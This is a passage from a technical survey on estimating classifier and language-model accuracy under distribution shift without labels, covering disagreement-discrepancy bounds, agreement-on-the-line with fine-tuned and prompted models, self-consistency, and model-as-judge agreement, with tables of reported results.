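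A simpler way to get a cautious estimate is to subtract a fixed margin from a point prediction. Rosenfeld and Garg used all datasets but one to choose margins that made 95% of the estimates safe, then applied them to the dataset left out. With the margin, ATC was safe in 94.4% of cases, and its average distance from the true accuracy rose to 15.0 points, the same as the critic bound's in that version of the experiment. COT was equally safe and slightly closer, at 14.0 points. A fixed margin therefore achieves much of what the critic does, but choosing it requires labeled data from other shifts. The remaining failures were also much worse, overestimating accuracy by an average of 8.8 points for ATC and 6.5 for COT.

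### Where the old and new data overlap

Some OOD inputs look just like ID inputs, so the training objective rewards the critic both for agreeing and for disagreeing with the model on nearly identical inputs. If such inputs are equally common in the ID and OOD data, agreeing and disagreeing on them give the same discrepancy, so training is unstable and can produce a critic that disagrees more than necessary.

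In *ODD* (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy), Mishra and Liu reduce the reward for disagreement where the ID and OOD sources overlap. They first train another classifier to tell ID from OOD inputs, then weight each OOD input by the probability this classifier assigns to its being OOD. An input with a probability of 0.95 counts almost fully, while one equally likely to come from either source counts half. This requires the further assumption that, within the overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to its OOD error than to its ID error.

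Mishra and Liu generated 4,000 artificial two-dimensional datasets with varying degrees of overlap. As the overlap grew, critics trained in the original way began to disagree with the model even on ID data, and they still disagreed on a large share of the OOD data. Overlap-aware critics kept agreeing with the model on ID data and disagreed less on OOD data, which brought the bound closer to the true accuracy.

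On ten of the image datasets, again without domain-adversarial networks, the new bound on raw scores was 11.9 points from the true accuracy on average, compared with 15.3 for the original, but the share of safe estimates fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. With δ = 0.01, at most 1% of the bounds should fail, so the 6.6% failure rate suggests that one of the assumptions did not always hold. Mishra and Liu suspect that their classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. When the new bound failed, it was too high by 2.9 points on average, much less than ATC's 8.2.

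Another test of the method used a text classifier trained to recognize toxic online comments. Its training data left out comments that mention Black people, and its accuracy fell from about 75% to 65% on those comments. The original method gave a lower limit on accuracy of about 58%, and the overlap-aware version gave about 63%.

### Training losses that miss the largest discrepancy

A critic that disagrees less gives a tighter bound, but the bound is only trustworthy if the critic disagrees nearly as much as it could. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that training with the usual losses can fail to produce such a critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

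The difficulty arises because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the critic changes, while a count of disagreements changes in jumps. Researchers therefore minimize a smooth substitute. For agreement on ID data they use the standard classification loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the critic's probability for the evaluated model's answer. For disagreement on OOD data, Rosenfeld and Garg use

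log(1 + exp(*s* − *m*))

where *s* is the critic's score for the model's answer and *m* is the average of its scores for all the other classes.

If a kind of input is 0.7 times as common in ID data as in OOD data, the best critic disagrees on it, because disagreeing adds 1 to the discrepancy for every 0.7 it subtracts. But with ten classes, a critic that minimizes the combined loss agrees on any input whose ID frequency is more than 0.56 times its OOD frequency, so it wrongly agrees when the ratio is between 0.56 and 1. This happens because the loss compares the critic's score for the model's answer with its average score for the other classes, although a single higher-scoring class is enough for a disagreement. With two classes, the average is just the other class's score, so the problem disappears.

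Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − *p*), which penalizes the probability the critic gives the model's answer but doesn't constrain how the critic divides the rest. They present a proof that minimizing the new combined loss always maximizes the discrepancy. The proof has a gap when there are more than two classes, because it assumes that a critic agrees with the model only if *p* is above one half. In the example, the loss is smallest at *p* = 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. If the critic spreads the remaining 0.59 evenly over nine classes, each gets less than 0.07, so the critic still agrees with the model. If it puts nearly all of the 0.59 on one class, it disagrees, as intended. Minimizing the new loss can therefore produce the best critic in cases where minimizing the old loss cannot, but it isn't guaranteed to.

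Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on the 11 datasets, with 130 combinations of shift and model. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. For domain-adversarial networks, it reduced the number of failed bounds from 13 to 6. With either loss, however, the bound failed more often than the formula allows when δ was small.

The new loss also makes the bound looser. In a separate experiment, Marchant and colleagues list results for 17 shifts with conventionally trained networks. The true error averages 39%, the bound from the old loss 71% and the bound from the new loss 80%. The new loss gives an uninformative bound of 100% on seven of the shifts, compared with three for the old loss. Training the critic better makes the bound safer, but some of the earlier tightness came from critics that missed disagreements.

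Marchant and colleagues also tried to break the bound by making tiny changes to the OOD images that caused the model to make mistakes while the critic still agreed with it. These changes target the assumption about the true rule. As they altered more of the images, up to half, the bounds increasingly underestimated the error. The bounds failed least often with the new loss, but neither version is reliable when someone can tamper with the inputs.

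### A cautious bound or a point prediction

None of these three studies tested ALine, so there is no direct comparison with line-based estimates. In Baek and colleagues' tests, ALine-D was off by 1.5 points on average across the eight shifts with strong linear trends. The critic bound was about 15 points from the true accuracy, but on a broader and probably harder set of shifts. If an application requires 80% accuracy and a model achieves 90%, ALine's estimate will probably be above 80%, but the critic bound may well be below it. The bound is more useful when deploying a bad model would be much worse than rejecting a good one.

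The critic bound needs only one trained model. The critic is a single linear layer on top of that model, so training a critic takes little compute. Both follow-up studies trained 30 critics for each bound and kept the one with the largest discrepancy. ALine needs at least three models trained for the same task, but no further training.

Both approaches have an imperfect warning sign that requires no OOD labels. A poor linear fit is the warning sign for ALine. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the critic's bound tends to be safer when the critic quickly and steadily reaches its highest agreement with the model on ID data. Slow or uneven progress suggests that the critic is too restricted to find the largest discrepancy.

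ALine assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line, which can fail when the models rely on the same shortcut. The critic can expose the shortcut if the network's features still contain the evidence the network ignores. Neither approach can detect a change in the correct answers. Mishra and Liu's more general bound allows for such changes by adding the combined ID and OOD error of the best single rule for both sources. Calculating that term requires OOD labels.

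## Fine-tuned foundation models

Most of the networks used to establish the agreement line trained for many passes over their task's data, often from random weights. Practitioners now more often start from a foundation model, a large pre-trained network, and adapt it briefly to the task. Copies adapted from the same foundation model start out almost identical and stay similar, so they may make the same mistakes on OOD data.

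That would be a problem for ALine, because agreement can fall along with accuracy only if the models' new mistakes differ. Saxena and colleagues tested whether this happens with three common ways of adapting a model:

- **Linear probing** leaves the pre-trained network unchanged and trains only a new output layer on its features.
- **Full fine-tuning** adjusts all the weights, usually in small steps.
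- **Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

### Three sources of variety

Saxena and colleagues made groups of models from a single foundation model, changing one thing within each group. In the first group, each model had a new output layer with different random starting weights. In the second, the models trained on the same data in different orders. In the third, each model trained on its own random 10% of the data. They also varied the length of training in every group, because fitting a line requires models with a range of ID accuracies.

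For images, they trained linear probes on CLIP features. For text, they used 450 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 Medium (2019) and OPT-125M (2022), language models that are tiny by current standards. They trained some copies to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (the SQuAD dataset) and tested them on questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. They trained others on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on SNLI, a similar dataset from a different source.

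ID and OOD agreement had a strong linear relationship in all three groups, but only random output layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With different data orders or subsets, the agreement line was much closer to the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement. ALine then predicts that the models lose little or no accuracy, however much they actually lose. The linearity check does not detect this error because the agreement relationship is still strongly linear.

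The table shows the average error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score. (If the true accuracy is 50% and the estimate is 60%, this error is 20%, not 10.)

| What differs between runs | CIFAR10C | SQuAD to Amazon | SQuAD to Reddit | MNLI to SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random output layer | 14.64 | 6.34 | 3.48 | 11.70 |
| Data order | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Data subset | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

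Small training sets can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on all the data in different orders did about as badly on CIFAR10C as those trained on subsets.

ALine-D's error of 14.64% for random output layers is an average over 19 corruptions, and most of it comes from four of them. On those four, three kinds of noise and one kind of blur, its error ranged from 37% to 66%. On the other 15, its error averaged 5.4%.

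Random output layers had a smaller advantage with full fine-tuning than with linear probes, and they were not always the best choice. For linear probes on GPT-2 Medium, the error in estimated accuracy on SNLI was 5.9% with random output layers and 5.3% with data subsets. When Saxena and colleagues fully fine-tuned CLIP, the errors on CIFAR10C were 29% with random output layers, 34% with data subsets and 70% with data order, so even the best estimates were poor.

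The result held across learning rates and batch sizes, and for three methods that train only a small part of GPT-2, including LoRA. CLIP probes trained on just ten labeled images per class still showed matching lines, but language models without fine-tuning did not.

For a ResNet18 trained from scratch for up to 200 epochs, by contrast, all three sources of variety gave matching lines, presumably because training for that long lets the runs diverge regardless of how they first differed.

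### Why the starting weights matter

These results seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, who found that separate training data made networks disagree more than separate initializations did. But Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement on ID data, between networks trained from scratch. ALine depends on how much agreement changes after a shift, and Saxena and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that random initialization affects this change more than separate training data does.

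The theory of Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter suggests a mechanism. It represents a linear classifier's weights as a mixture of the best possible weights *w*\* and a random direction *ε*:

*w* = α*w*\* + β*ε*, with α² + β² = 1

Training increases α, but a classifier whose training stops before the optimum keeps part of its random initialization. For two symmetric Gaussian classes, the agreement between two classifiers depends only on their accuracies and their similarity, which is 1 if they always give the same answer and 0 if their scores vary independently within each class.

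Suppose a shift multiplies the probit of every accuracy by 0.6, so the accuracy line has a slope of 0.6 and passes through the origin. Two classifiers that each have 90% ID accuracy then have 77.9% OOD accuracy. In the theory's standard example, their similarity is about 0.41 if they start from independent random weights. The table compares them with a hypothetical pair that has the same accuracies but a similarity of 0.95, as might happen if both classifiers started from the same weights.

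| Similarity | ID agreement | OOD agreement | OOD agreement needed to match the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 85.5% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| 0.95 | 95.6% | 92.5% | 84.7% |

The first pair is almost exactly on the accuracy line. The second pair agrees too often after the shift. A line from the origin through this pair has a slope of 0.84, so ALine-S would predict an OOD accuracy of 86% instead of 78%.

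In this theory, random starts are not always enough. If most of the variation in the data lies in a few directions, similarity varies widely from pair to pair, and many pairs fall off the line. Severe shifts also narrow the range of similarities that keep a pair on the line. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter found that their conditions predicted well when the lines match for deep networks and CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, as long as they measured the shift in the network's last internal features rather than in the pixels.

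Both studies found matching lines for linear classifiers, which corrects the earlier belief that only neural networks have them.

### Agreement between written answers

Two models' answers to a question can partly agree. If one model answers "in March 2019" and another answers "March 2019", two of the first answer's three words appear in the second, and both of the second answer's words appear in the first, which gives an F1 score of 0.8. The models' agreement is the average of this score over all questions.

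In the SQuAD experiments above, the new output layer scored each word of the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. Saxena and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write its answers freely. This model keeps its original output layer, so they randomized the initial values of the added LoRA weights instead.

Here all three sources of variety gave matching lines. Saxena and colleagues think the huge number of possible answers already makes the models differ enough. Data subsets still gave the largest percentage errors on all four test sets, for example 10.1% on Reddit compared with 6.6% for the other two sources. The study did not include longer texts, such as essays or summaries.

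### Mixing different base models

Another way to get variety is to fine-tune several different foundation models for the same task. This could fail because models with different pre-training might lose different amounts of accuracy under the same shift, and so have no common accuracy line. They might also agree too little, or agree more when their pre-training data is similar, which would scatter the agreement points.

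Image classifiers built on CLIP and on several other pre-trained networks follow different accuracy lines. But the 11 language models that Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned all fell on the same accuracy line, and the agreement line closely matched it, even for pairs with different base models. These models had up to seven billion parameters and included versions of GPT-2 and OPT, Llama 2, and the chat-oriented models Alpaca and Vicuna.

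This helps anyone who can download several fine-tuned models for the same task. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the language models fell on the same line because their pre-training data were more similar than the image models' data. If so, the result may not extend to a language model with very unusual training data.

They also found matching lines for freely written answers from the GPT and OPT families, including on questions translated from Spanish. The models lost little accuracy on three of the test sets in the main experiments. Those cases are easier because accuracy and agreement both stay near the diagonal when a shift does little harm.

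### Comparison with confidence methods

Saxena and colleagues compared ALine with the other estimators on ensembles with random output layers and, for text, different base models. The table shows average errors as percentages of the true score. For OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects in four visual styles, it gives the mean of the four published results.

| OOD data | ALine-S | ALine-D | Naive agreement | ATC | Average confidence | DoC |
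|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10C | 4.73 | 5.44 | 17.39 | 6.90 | 11.49 | 11.91 |
| CIFAR10.1 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 16.95 | 2.60 | 4.93 | 5.36 |
| CIFAR100C | 6.79 | 7.17 | 17.66 | 8.18 | 17.58 | 14.96 |
| ImageNet-C | 14.17 | 15.03 | 32.27 | 15.90 | 22.83 | 13.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 8.43 | 8.44 | 22.21 | 3.02 | 15.53 | 8.43 |
| FMoW | 7.29 | 14.26 | 141.31 | 12.17 | 19.87 | 8.76 |
| OfficeHome | 11.90 | 14.78 | 37.53 | 46.06 | 29.89 | 44.37 |
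| SQuAD to Reddit | 3.48 | 3.61 | 26.56 | 19.06 | 30.94 | 9.18 |
| SQuAD to Amazon | 4.93 | 3.61 | 26.46 | 24.35 | 34.93 | 7.31 |
| SQuAD to New York Times | 1.75 | 1.64 | 23.46 | 4.01 | 25.96 | 2.80 |
| SQuAD to new Wikipedia | 6.58 | 6.33 | 25.24 | 5.18 | 25.96 | 7.50 |
| MNLI to other genres | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 12.00 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 2.10 | 2.90 | 2.50 | 6.30 | 3.80 | 8.40 |

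At least one version of ALine beat all the confidence methods in most rows. Both versions lost to DoC on ImageNet-C and to ATC on ImageNet-V2 and the new Wikipedia questions. ATC had also beaten ALine on ImageNet-V2 in Baek and colleagues' original tests. But ALine-S usually did better than ALine-D, which was the reverse of the original result.

DoC came closer to ALine than ATC did on three of the four SQuAD tests, and its error was never more than about six percentage points higher than ALine's. Saxena and colleagues report that the next-best confidence method had an error up to 20 points higher, but that figure applies to ATC. The comparison is also uneven because confidence methods have no natural version for F1. They had to predict how often an answer matches the correct one exactly, while ALine could predict the F1 score directly.

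ALine-D also did better than ProjNorm, which produces a score instead of an accuracy estimate. ALine-D's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true scores on both the Amazon and Reddit questions, compared with 0.64 and 0.79 for ProjNorm.

### The shifts left out

The comparison leaves out shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or lower. The rule is fair in principle because a user can apply it without OOD labels, but it removes ALine's worst failures from the main results. Saxena and colleagues report these 12 shifts separately, and ATC had a lower error than both versions of ALine on ten of them.

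| Excluded shift | R² of the agreement line | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10C, Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 56.67 | 65.59 | 42.77 |
| CIFAR100C, glass blur | 0.93 | 63.45 | 66.03 | 25.47 |
| ImageNet-C, glass blur | 0.87 | 71.84 | 74.20 | 15.97 |
| iWildCam | 0.85 | 25.29 | 22.05 | 37.25 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.59 | 6.44 | 10.14 | 6.46 |

ALine's estimates were off by about 65% on the shift with an R² of 0.93, but by 10% or less on Camelyon17, where R² was only 0.59. R² therefore does not indicate how large the error will be. The cutoff of 0.95 may also be specific to these models and datasets.

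### Newer fine-tuned models

In a 2025 benchmark that did not repeat the full experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two image architectures on PACS, starting from weights pre-trained on labeled images, with MoCo, or with CLIP. MoCo learns by comparing altered copies of unlabeled images. The agreement-based estimator ranked models best when the weights came from labeled images, whereas ATC and two other leading methods did best with CLIP. Yu and colleagues suggest that the GDE may hold better after pre-training on labels, but they did not test this explanation.

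Across the benchmark's other fine-tuned image models, the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy was 0.94 on OfficeHome and 0.93 on NICO++, where the backgrounds change. It was 0.43 on DomainNet, which has six visual styles, and 0.16 on the photographs of blond men. On chest X-rays of women who were ill, it was −0.53, so the estimator tended to rank the worse models higher. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network does not remove the problem of misleading cues.

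Language models often keep their original output layer during fine-tuning, which rules out the most reliable source of variety. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models this way, including OLMo 2 and OPT models with up to about 30 billion parameters, using LoRA and at most 128 examples. They measured accuracy but not agreement. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model's accuracy was 96.1% on ID examples, 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, a test with deliberately confusing sentence pairs on which guessing would give 50%.

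Checkpoints that beat the accuracy expected from their ID scores on one test set did not consistently do so on others. For some models and pairs of test sets, checkpoints that did better than expected on one tended to do worse on the other. A user therefore can't assume that a model will be on the same side of the accuracy line on a new shift as it was on an earlier one.

Using a random output layer makes accuracy easier to predict, but it may also make the models worse. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Kumar and others found that fine-tuning with a random output layer can distort the pre-trained features and reduce OOD accuracy. Linear probing avoids this risk because it leaves the features unchanged.

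Mixing fine-tuned and prompted models in one ensemble is risky. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) compared fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with the original models prompted with a few examples. Fine-tuning greatly improved ID accuracy but lowered accuracy on difficult OOD test sets by 5.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0% for Gemini. For those tests, the two versions of each model therefore cannot lie on a single line where OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy.

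Fine-tuned models can also agree too little. *Page image classifier fine-tuned on century-spanning archives of scanned documents* (2026) compared classifiers on 649,508 unlabeled pages. Versions of CLIP that used different category descriptions agreed on as few as 19% of the pages. Two models that disagree on 81% of inputs must have an average error of at least 40.5%, so at least one of them was unusable, however well it had done on the labeled test pages. Classifiers that used only images gave much more consistent labels, and the archivists found their mix of categories plausible. These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than the CLIP disagreement is of error, because the image-only classifiers could be making the same mistakes.

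## Language models used without fine-tuning

Many people use language models without fine-tuning them, by writing instructions in a prompt and relying on the training the developer has already done. Anyone can send the same questions to several such models and count how often their answers agree. But the methods for estimating accuracy from agreement make assumptions that are less clearly true of prompted models.

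ALine compares agreement on ID data with agreement on OOD data. A prompted model has no training set for the task, so no dataset is clearly ID. A user can choose a labeled dataset as the reference, but some models may have been pre-trained on its questions and answers, which would make their accuracy and agreement on it misleadingly high. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, checked for this problem when testing whether models can infer a voter's race from a name. The better models still beat the standard statistical method in Alabama and South Carolina, which have never posted their voter files online, so memorized records probably don't explain the result.

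It is also less clear what counts as one model, because an accuracy estimate applies to a model together with its prompt, settings and access route. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) asked commercial models which way the letters on an eye chart pointed. Through its API, Claude was right on 98.6% of the letters with a detailed prompt and 50.1% with a shorter one. With the detailed prompt in the consumer app, it was right on 72% to 74%.

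Measuring agreement between free-text answers requires a rule for when two answers match. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) compared yes-or-no answers directly, numbers by value, and other short answers by word overlap. When a model wrote out its reasoning, a second language model first extracted the final answer. Extraction errors can change the measured agreement even if the models' answers stay the same.

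Agreement could be useful for ranking tasks or models by accuracy, or for estimating the accuracy itself, and these claims need separate evidence.

### The agreement line without fine-tuning

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* provides the most direct test of the agreement line. Saxena and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open language model, from different stages of its pre-training. They prompted each checkpoint without fine-tuning it, then compared F1 scores on ID and OOD data, as well as agreement between checkpoints on each.

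Both linear trends were weak. Saxena and colleagues infer that a base model's robustness varies widely during pre-training, so two checkpoints with the same ID score can have quite different OOD scores. They advise against relying on the agreement line for pre-trained checkpoints that have not been fine-tuned.

This failure could be detected without labels, because agreement was scattered as well as accuracy. Some of the fine-tuned ensembles failed in a worse way, with agreement that followed a straight line but had the wrong slope. But the OLMo test covers one fairly small model at different stages of training. Someone choosing among finished models from several companies might find a clearer trend or none at all.

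The other studies in this section measure agreement and accuracy on the same data, without comparing them before and after a shift. They therefore test naive agreement and the ranking of tasks or models, but not whether the agreement line matches the accuracy line.

### Agreement across eight naming tasks

Dasanaike proposes agreement between models as a quick check of whether names carry enough information for a task. Three models, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus, classified the same people in eight settings. The table shows the models' average pairwise agreement and average accuracy.

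| Setting | Agreement | Accuracy | Agreement minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US elected officials, race | 90.4% | 86.4% | 4.0 |
| North Carolina voters, race | 87.2% | 78.4% | 8.8 |
| Florida voters, race | 86.4% | 75.2% | 11.2 |
| Alabama voters, race | 85.7% | 73.4% | 12.3 |
| South Carolina voters, race | 84.9% | 70.8% | 14.1 |
| Lebanese voters, religious sect | 58.5% | 48.3% | 10.2 |
| Bihar land records, caste | 46.6% | 58.2% | −11.6 |
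| Rajasthan council heads, caste | 30.7% | 35.0% | −4.3 |

Agreement ranks the settings almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The only error is that Lebanon ranks above Bihar. The ranking requires no labels and is useful to someone deciding whether to label names by race or by caste.

Agreement differs from accuracy by 9.6 points on average, and it is too high in some settings and too low in others. Subtracting a constant would improve the American estimates but make the Indian ones worse. Fitting a straight line to all eight settings requires labels for each, and the resulting estimates are still off by about 10 points in Bihar and 8 in Lebanon.

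There are also only eight settings, and five of them involve the same American task. Agreement varies by only 2.3 points across the four voter files, so much of the ordinary correlation of 0.94 comes from the difference between the American settings and the other three. Ranking the American settings by agreement still gives the correct order of accuracy, but small differences in agreement correspond to much larger differences in accuracy. Between South Carolina voters and elected officials, for example, agreement rises by 5.5 points and accuracy by 15.6.

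The voter samples contained equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Real populations are usually less balanced, and uncertain models may all choose the largest group. Even on a balanced sample, GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning effort classified 91% of voters as White. Its accuracy was only 33%, compared with 73% with reasoning switched off. Two models that each classified 91% of a sample as White would agree on at least 82% of it, whatever their accuracy.

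### Agreement with a consensus

The eye-chart study found an even closer relationship, but it measured agreement differently. Wasif and colleagues used charts on which every letter is an E pointing left, right, up or down. The letters all pointed the same way on four charts and in mixed directions on two. Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini each read the charts in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, and the accuracy of these eight combinations ranged from 43% to 97%.

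Wasif and colleagues took the most common answer for each letter across all models, modes and operators, and counted how often each combination matched it. The match rate had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. It was also close to accuracy in value, at 97.2% against 97.0% for GPT in fast mode, 67.7% against 64.1% for Grok and 44.2% against 43.0% for Gemini.

If the consensus is right on every letter, a model's match rate equals its accuracy. If the consensus is wrong on 5% of letters, the two can differ by at most five points. The high correlation therefore mainly shows that the consensus was nearly always right on these charts.

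The vote could easily have been wrong on the upward-pointing chart. GPT read this chart well in both modes, as did Grok in reasoning mode, but Claude in fast mode got none of the letters right, and neither did Gemini. Average accuracy on the chart across the eight combinations of model and mode was almost exactly 50%. Claude mostly read the letters as pointing down. If "down" had won the vote and all six charts counted equally, GPT's match rate in fast mode would have dropped from 97% to about 81% with no change in its accuracy, and Claude would probably have overtaken it.

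The eight combinations are not independent evidence either, because they come from four models reading the same few charts, and each combination contributes to the consensus used to judge it. Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the correlation slightly too high, and that a bias shared by most models would make the method's results wrong. They suggest also checking whether the models' answers lean in one direction, which requires no answer key.

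Direct agreement among the models was much lower, with all four giving the same answer on only 31.8% of letters in fast mode and 43.8% in reasoning mode. Models that often disagree can still produce a good consensus, as long as their mistakes differ.

### How shared errors change the level

The overlap identity explains why agreement can be either too high or too low. Suppose two models are each wrong on a share *e* of the questions. Let *c* be the chance that the second model is wrong on a question the first gets wrong, and *q* the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Substituting *w* = *ce* and *s* = *cqe* into the identity gives

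agreement − accuracy = *e*[*c*(1 + *q*) − 1]

Agreement equals accuracy only when *c* = 1/(1 + *q*). If *q* is 0.60, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard, *c* must be 0.625 for the two to be equal. The table gives an example with two models that are both 80% accurate.

| *c*, the other model is wrong too | *q*, both give the same wrong answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 73.3% |
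| 0.50 | 0.60 | 76.0% |
| 0.625 | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 85.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 90.4% |

The same reasoning gives a minimum for the shared errors in Dasanaike's data. Two models cannot both be right more often than their average accuracy, so any agreement above that must come from identical mistakes. In Florida, an average pair must therefore give the same wrong answer for at least 11.2% of voters, which is at least 45% of the mistakes an average model makes there. In Bihar, the mistakes overlapped less relative to the error rate, so agreement was below accuracy.

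More accurate models do not necessarily solve this problem, because the same-wrong rate rises with accuracy. In a regression by Kim and colleagues, the rate was 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 0.74 if both were one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company added only 0.02 on this leaderboard. On their other leaderboard, accuracy had a smaller effect, but sharing a base architecture added 0.08.

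A formula fitted to older models may therefore overestimate the accuracy of newer ones if the newer models give the same wrong answer more often and their mistakes still fall on the same questions. If *c* fell enough to offset the higher same-wrong rate, the formula would not overestimate accuracy and could underestimate it.

### Using one model as the answer key

A common way to evaluate language models is to use one to judge the others. On multiple-choice questions, this means treating the judge's answers as correct, so each model's score is how often it agrees with the judge.

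Kim and colleagues tested this using the most accurate model from each of several companies as a judge. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models and underestimated that of stronger ones. Their estimates were often especially high, relative to true accuracy, for models from their own company.

Suppose the judge is 90% accurate and another model is 70% accurate. Suppose also that both are wrong on 8% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 5%. Both are then right on 68%, so they agree on 73%, three points above the weaker model's accuracy. If the weaker model were the judge, the estimate for the stronger model would also be 73%, 17 points too low. The agreement rate is the same whichever model is the judge, so it cannot equal both models' accuracies when they differ.

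A strong judge can still rank weaker models well if it shares mistakes with each of them to a similar extent. Kim and colleagues recommend using labeled data to correct the estimate for each pair of judge and model.

### Repeated samples from one model

A user with only one model can ask it the same question several times. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the answers may differ. The calibration theorem of Jiang and colleagues implies that two answers would agree as often as a single answer is correct if the model gave each answer as often as that answer was correct.

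In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate course had collected by asking each question 50 times. Most of the answers came from small and large versions of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option multiple-choice questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

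Ding measured self-consistency, the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. The table compares this share with the accuracy of the most common answer. Each pair of rows uses the same questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Self-consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 mini | 46% | 24% |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 | 46% | 17% |
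| GPQA | GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 80% | 52% |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79% | 58% |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 58% | 36% |
| AIME | GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 61% | 44% |

Self-consistency correctly ranks accuracy on GPQA above accuracy on AIME, though partly because GPQA's four answer options make repeated answers more likely. It does not reliably rank models. On GPQA, the larger model was more consistent but slightly less accurate. On AIME, the two models were equally consistent, but the larger one was clearly less accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on GPQA raised accuracy by six points but left self-consistency almost unchanged.

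These figures also allow an indirect test of the GDE for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. If a share *C* of the samples gives the most common answer, two random samples agree with probability at least *C*². The average *C* is 0.89, so average agreement is at least 0.89², or 79%. A sample can be right only if the most common answer is right (48% of questions) or if the sample gives a different answer (11% of the time), so accuracy is at most 59%. Agreement therefore overestimates accuracy by at least 20 percentage points.

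The course data did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions using known versions. Both models were 48% accurate, but self-consistency was still 89% for the larger model and 82% for the smaller. In a smaller test of three Claude models, Claude Opus 4.7 had a self-consistency of 94% and an accuracy of 58%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 63%. The difference in accuracy is only about two of the 48 questions, so it does not show that Opus is less accurate. The gap between Opus's self-consistency and its accuracy is much too large to be chance.

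Agreement between models from different companies was closer to their accuracy. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave the same most common answer on 48% to 63% of 46 shared questions, roughly the same range as their accuracies. This is encouraging for naive agreement between different models, but with so few questions, each rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were also both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance under Ding's estimate.

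Models may make consistent mistakes because of a bias toward certain answer positions. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, both GPT-4.1 models still chose option D only about 15% of the time. Repeated samples would all share this bias, so drawing more would not remove it.

Wasif and colleagues found the same weakness on the eye charts. In fast mode, each model labeled all the letters on a one-direction chart the same way in 96% to 100% of trials. Gemini did so in 96% of trials but labeled only 43% of letters correctly overall.

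### When models agree with each other more than with people

Models from different companies can also agree too much. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles et al., 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 had to identify why a student had answered wrongly. The options included a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method, and too little information to tell. Two researchers independently labeled the same 100 excerpts, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

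The study reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but only 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the final human labels. Given the class frequencies, this corresponds to roughly 85% agreement between models and 70% accuracy. Using agreement as the estimate of accuracy would therefore overestimate it by about 15 points.

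The models tended to make the same mistake of diagnosing a conceptual gap. The researchers judged that 21 excerpts contained too little information, but each model classified only 9 or 10 that way. In one excerpt, the recording cut off in the middle of a student's calculation. The researchers withheld a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

Combining the models by majority vote did not help, giving a kappa of 0.568 with the human labels. A newer Gemini model with the maximum reasoning effort reached 0.594, about the same as the best of the original three. The models had the same instructions and 17 worked examples, so an unclear definition in the prompt could have led them all to the same wrong label, although the study did not test this.

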